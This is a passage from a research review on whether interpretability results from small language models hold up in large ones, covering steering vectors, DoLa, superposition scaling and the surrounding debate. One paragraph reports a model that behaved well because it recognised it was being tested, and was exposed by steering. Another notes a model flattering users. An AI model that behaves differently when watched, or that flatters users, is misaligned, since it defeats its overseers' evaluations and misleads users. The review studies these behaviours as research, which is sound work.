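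Later researchers obtained larger radii by adding adversarial training and tuning the noise, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Others extended the guarantee to regions of different shapes, which allow larger changes in some directions than in others. The overview also mentions a line of negative results about the technique.

### A scaling law from a toy model

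Language models seem to share a crude property of toy models of superposition, though they may not have the toy models' regular shapes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a modified toy model to explain why loss falls so predictably as language models grow.

The experiments varied the strength of superposition and how quickly features become rarer. With weak superposition, the network stores only the most common features, so its loss is set by the total frequency of the features it leaves out. Widening the network helps by an amount that depends on the data. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. If many directions are well spread out in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss for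 a wide range of feature frequencies.

The researchers then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token scores. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^α + L₀,

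where L₀ covers everything that width does not affect. The toy model predicts α = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

This is close for a model with no transformer layers, though both figures are a little low. The overlap result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The exponent could also have a cause other than superposition. Liu and colleagues mention another toy model that predicts the same dependence on width, because many parts of the network do the same job with independent noise that averages out. Wider language models are usually deeper as well, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Above 70 billion parameters, developers seem to have added mostly depth, and the researchers expect a different kind of scaling to become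 important there.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Small models can also be used to predict how a larger one will respond to a change in its training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, with one of each size trained on each of several data mixtures. Their losses were highly correlated across mixtures, although the small models used 175 times less computing power. The strength of the correlation depended on the test text and the size of the small model.

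The researchers changed the whole data mixture and trained both models on it, so their problem was easier than the one influence functions address, which is tracing one answer to one document. A good proxy for choosing between mixtures may not help with that, and 760 million parameters is still small.

Design choices can also carry over from small models to large ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) studied lenses, which translate a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. Full-sized lenses need a lot of computing resources, so they used GPT-2 small to look for a smaller design. The design they chose agreed with the full-sized lens on the top prediction 88.8% of the time at the last layer, but only 56.7% at the first. Comparisons on 8-billion-parameter models supported the choice, and they then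 trained 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They ran only eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model, which shows that training can run at that size but not that the finished lenses would work well.

### What the successes have in common

Several of these findings concern something researchers could measure the same way at every model size. Anyone can feed a model repeated random tokens and see which heads copy them, or train two models on the same data and compare their losses. This makes it easy to check whether a result transfers, but some results still don't. For example, researchers compared influence functions with retraining in both small and large networks and found that the two agreed less in the large ones.

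The proof behind randomised smoothing doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so it holds for large models too. It only covers changes to the input within a limited Euclidean distance. Proofs that a method fails can also apply to networks of any size. For example, the argument that guided backpropagation reconstructs its input applies to deep networks as well as shallow ones.

A prediction is harder to adjust afterwards if it was made before the large model was tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the loss came within 0.11 of the forecast from smaller models, and three of the four interpretability measures were close to their forecasts, though the company that built the model had chosen the measures itself. The superposition account is less clearly an advance prediction, because the scaling of language models was already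 known when Liu and colleagues built their toy model. Olsson and colleagues stated clearly in advance that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but this now looks mistaken for learning from examples.

The claims that survived also tend to be modest, such as that large models contain heads that copy, or that the overlap between directions shrinks with width. Claims about exactly which heads do a particular job, or how much of a model's behaviour one mechanism explains, have held up less well. This may be a real pattern, but it rests on about half a dozen cases picked because they had gone fairly well. None of these studies took a random sample of findings from small models and retested them in large ones, so we can't say how often such findings hold up.

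## Does this record justify distrust of results from small models?

These failures show that researchers often accepted methods too easily, but few of them concern model size. Critics of interpretability research cite several of them as evidence that studying neurons and circuits is a poor use of effort. However, steering, the alternative that two leading critics prefer, also works on some models and fails on others of the same size. Justifying a general distrust of small models would require comparing how often findings from small and large models hold up elsewhere.

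### The sceptical case

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers, that large networks are complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is equally misguided to try to understand a network by starting with its neurons.

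They also argue that a readable explanation of an advanced model has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte. If such a short text could describe the model, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

The argument about length is a strong objection to trying to explain an entire model, but a weaker one to trying to explain a single behaviour. An explanation of how Chinchilla matches an answer to its letter does not have to include all the historical facts stored in Chinchilla. The point about unusual cases has better support, since the explanations of both Chinchilla and GPT-2 small were weakest on unfamiliar kinds of input, but this weakness is not specific to large models.

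Hendrycks and Hiscott base the rest of their case on a record of five disappointments: feature visualisation, saliency maps, the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset, the Chinchilla circuit and sparse autoencoders. They conclude that the returns from a decade of work have been close to zero and that the field deserves fewer resources.

These examples provide little evidence about whether results from small models are misleading. Only the Chinchilla example concerns model size, and even there researchers had no circuit from a smaller Chinchilla for comparison. Guided backpropagation already failed on small digit classifiers. The BERT illusion appeared when researchers changed the text but kept the same model. Nobody had shown that sparse autoencoders beat simpler detectors at any size. The examples are, however, good evidence that convincing pictures and readable descriptions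 are poor tests of a method.

### How steering works

Hendrycks and Hiscott want research to start from representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can find and change without working out a circuit. They credit this approach, called representation engineering, with making models more honest and harder to attack. They describe some of these results as their own, so they have a stake in the approach. They list no failures for it, but other researchers have since published several.

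A common tool of this approach is the steering vector. To make one, researchers collect N questions, each with an answer that shows some behaviour (y⁺) and an answer that does not (y⁻). They record the activation a at one layer for each answer and average the differences:

s = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

While the model is answering a new question, they add a multiple of this vector to its activation h at the same layer:

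h → h + λs.

If honest answers have an average activation of (3, 1) and dishonest ones (1, 1), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it with λ = 1 changes an activation of (1.5, 4) to (3.5, 4), which moves it towards the honest side. The method changes no weights and needs far less data than retraining.

### When steering pushes the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality, opinions and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers on 500 other questions.

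On average, the vectors pushed the model in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions they made the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun and colleagues could partly predict which behaviours would be hard to steer. Steering worked better when the differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer pointed in similar directions across training questions. If two of three questions give a difference of (1, 0) and the third gives (−1, 0), the average is (⅓, 0), which is short and points the wrong way for the third question. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the steering direction.

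Steering vectors trained on the same questions with differently worded prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but steered about equally well. A vector that works is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses for a behaviour.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, attributes the unreliability to using a straight steering direction for behaviours that the model often represents non-linearly. That is plausible, but scattered differences could also mean that a dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction. Neither study compares models of different sizes.

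### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of steering. It tested three methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the final layer's token probabilities with an earlier layer's instead of adding a vector, and favours tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Suppose the final layer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, and an earlier layer gives them 0.2 and 0.03. DoLa picks the right answer because its probability has grown tenfold, while the wrong answer's has only doubled.

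The DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 23% to 26% for a Pythia model. Of the other eight models, five showed no change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. Their correction to the original scoring also cut the original Llama's gain on another measure from 0.23 to 0.11.

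They trace the failure to DoLa's assumption that the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one across layers. In the models they plotted, both answers stayed improbable until the same layer, where both rose sharply. If an earlier layer gives each answer a probability of 0.01, and the final layer gives the wrong one 0.40 and the right one 0.30, the wrong answer has grown more, so DoLa repeats the model's mistake.

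The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average activations of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. Researchers add it to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and researchers substitute it for the activation in a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector restored at least a given fraction of the accuracy that five examples produce.

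| Method | At least 50% restored | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors rest on the idea that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task. In GPT-J, performance levelled off after about ten heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total.

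Size does not explain these results. Most of the models on which DoLa failed were about as large as the one on which it had worked, and task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' layers, heads and vocabularies and found no pattern that accounted for the failures. A result from one 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be a poor guide to another of the same size.

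### Does steering get weaker in larger models?

Studies that vary model size have produced conflicting results. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered three Llama 2 models towards or away from refusing harmful requests. Their fitted curve puts the peak effect at about 0.21 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so it would match almost any decline, and the study covers only one behaviour.

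In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also gave significantly better results than a 32-billion one in 8 of 16 combinations of method and dataset, and worse in 2. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where the average effect more than tripled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, though it levelled off above 2.8 billion.

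Some of these trends may come from the units used to measure steering strength. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the effect at first seemed to grow steadily with the size of Qwen3 models. But the lengths of the activations and steering vectors varied between models, so the same setting moved the activation by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. Once the researchers made the interventions comparable, they detected no trend, although their test could have missed a moderate one.

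A more direct test takes a direction from one model and tries it in another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled texts, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and applied that map to the direction.

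One direction separated correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Recovery is the share of the accuracy gain from a model's own direction, built from labelled examples, that a direction transferred from another model also achieves. For example, if a model gets 58% right by itself, 82% with its own direction and 79% with a transferred one, the transfer recovers 21 of the 24 points, or 88%. When the texts used to fit the map included unlabelled questions with candidate answers, average recovery was 88% on ARC, a set of exam-style questions, and 98% on TruthfulQA. With a map fitted only on ordinary questions, it was 16% on ARC and 77% on TruthfulQA. Random directions did not improve accuracy.

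A direction for refusing requests also transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one with no loss, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that researchers could rebuild that direction in the large model from the same prompts. The correctness result is more useful because it means researchers don't have to label examples for the new model. It shows that some findings transfer well between models of very different sizes, provided researchers can run the new model on suitable texts. Armstrong and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoder features or circuits.

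In their data, testing on a small model also made one method look worse than it is. On ARC, the 1-billion-parameter Llama's own correctness direction lowered its accuracy from 37% to 34%, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's raised it from 58% to 93%. Someone who had tried the method only with the small Llama on ARC would have abandoned it.

### The defence of small models

Defenders of small models value them because researchers can check an explanation against a known answer. They compare small networks with Mendel's peas, which were simple enough that he could count inherited traits, and with laboratory mice. Many drugs that work in mice fail in people, but medical researchers still use mice because they can control the conditions and intervene.

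On this view, a failure at scale does not discredit a result that was claimed only for small networks. But drug developers who test on mice expect to run trials on people before they sell a drug, and research on models has often lacked an equivalent step. The DoLa paper, for example, tested its method on a single family of models.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. He writes that they should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up. He also disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing, noting that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. But he concedes that he can't point to a success in AI safety. When a version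 of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, OpenAI found and fixed the problem through behavioural testing and changes to training and prompts, as far as the public knows.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he bets that within five to ten years researchers will be able to scan even very advanced models reliably for problems, and he says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027. He describes failures as leading to better methods, as when neurons with mixed meanings held up progress until sparse autoencoders separated the concepts. But a month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The history Amodei describes shows that researchers keep replacing failed methods, but it doesn't show that the replacements will be good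 enough.

### Pragmatic and ambitious approaches

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a position closer to the sceptics in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team drops reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal and proposes judging methods by objective tasks related to the safety of future systems. It leaves toy models and models as small as GPT-2 small off its list of good places to start, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. The team says such projects can still be excellent, but it wants a stronger justification for them.

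The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found misbehaviour in 0% of cases because the model had become good at noticing that it was being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that Anthropic's researchers took the difference between activations for prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. This result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for steering, though the 8% is informative only if the steered model behaves as it would with real users.

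The team's own history is a better argument for using objective tasks than for avoiding small models. The team reports that in the six months after sparse autoencoders succeeded on a one-layer transformer, it learned little about whether they could deliver interpretable representations. Researchers scaled the method to frontier models during that time, but they measured reconstruction error, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so scaling up did not establish whether the method was useful.

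Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained an autoencoder on GPT-4, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that people who understand why a method works have some warning before it stops working. As evidence, he cites small language models trained to have very few connections, whose circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The GPT-2 small circuit, by comparison, has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao accepts that this technique can't itself scale to the largest models, but he expects researchers to learn how to approach GPT-2 by fully understanding GPT-1, and then to continue in the same way with larger models.

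That hope is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of transfer that is in doubt. Gao's circuits also come from models built to be readable, so they don't show that ordinary models of the same size contain equally simple circuits. One commenter on his essay objects that a person can never hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even approximate explanations are hard to trust because networks compensate for missing parts. Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares both approaches and concludes that neither is preferable in general.

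### Famous cases are a selected sample

Neither side says how many methods researchers have tried, and a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate without that total. Suppose researchers tried 100 methods on small models and 60 of them also worked on large ones. If one in five failures and one in twenty successes became well known, people would remember eight failures and three successes. They would then put the failure rate at 73% instead of the true 40%.

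The bias could also run the other way, because someone who tries a small-model method on a large model and gets nothing may never publish the attempt. Relatedly, Gao says few researchers want to write a paper whose result is more rigorous than an earlier one but looks no more impressive. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of Google DeepMind's approach, argues that judging work against simple baselines also selects for work that beats the baseline rather than work that produces understanding.

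The defenders select their examples too. Potts reminds discouraged colleagues that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. He lists those fields because they succeeded, and he leaves out dismissed fields that stayed irrelevant.

The result also depends on whether one counts methods or ideas, since two of the failed methods rest on ideas that could be counted as successes. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes as detectors, but a linear probe works only if activations contain a usable direction for the concept, so that result is consistent with the idea that features are directions. The one-layer transformer's method of adding on a circle was not found in Llama's answers to questions about months, although Llama does represent numbers on circles.

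### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start with a list of findings chosen before anyone knew whether they held up in larger models. The list could include every method from certain conferences and years that researchers first demonstrated on a small model. Findings that nobody had retested would stay on the list, marked as unknown, and whoever did the count would have to retest at least a random sample of them.

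Each finding would also need a precise claim about what should transfer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses which aspects of a claim about one model should hold in others, and proposes several ways in which mechanisms might correspond. Whether a finding transfers can depend on which aspect is tested. In the Pythia models, the types of head in the "Mary and John" circuit mostly persisted across sizes, while individual heads gained and lost their roles during training.

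The threshold for success matters just as much. Da Silva and colleagues report that function vectors with the best settings succeed in 76% of cases if success means restoring half of the accuracy, and in 28% if it means restoring all of it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging an insight by whether it helps people make decisions outside interpretability research. Many true findings about small models would fail that test even if they also held in larger models.

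To show that size caused the failures, retests would have to vary model size and little else. Model families such as Pythia make this easier. Each test would also need a randomised baseline and several training runs, because a chance result from one run could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of scale.

Most importantly, the count would need a comparison group of findings first made on large models and retested on other large models. Special distrust of small models would be justified only if their findings failed more often than those in the comparison group. A 40% failure rate on large models would not be enough by itself, because DoLa's record suggests that findings from one mid-sized model may fail on others about as often. A small sample could not measure the difference reliably. With 40 findings in each group and failure rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference is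 about 22 percentage points.
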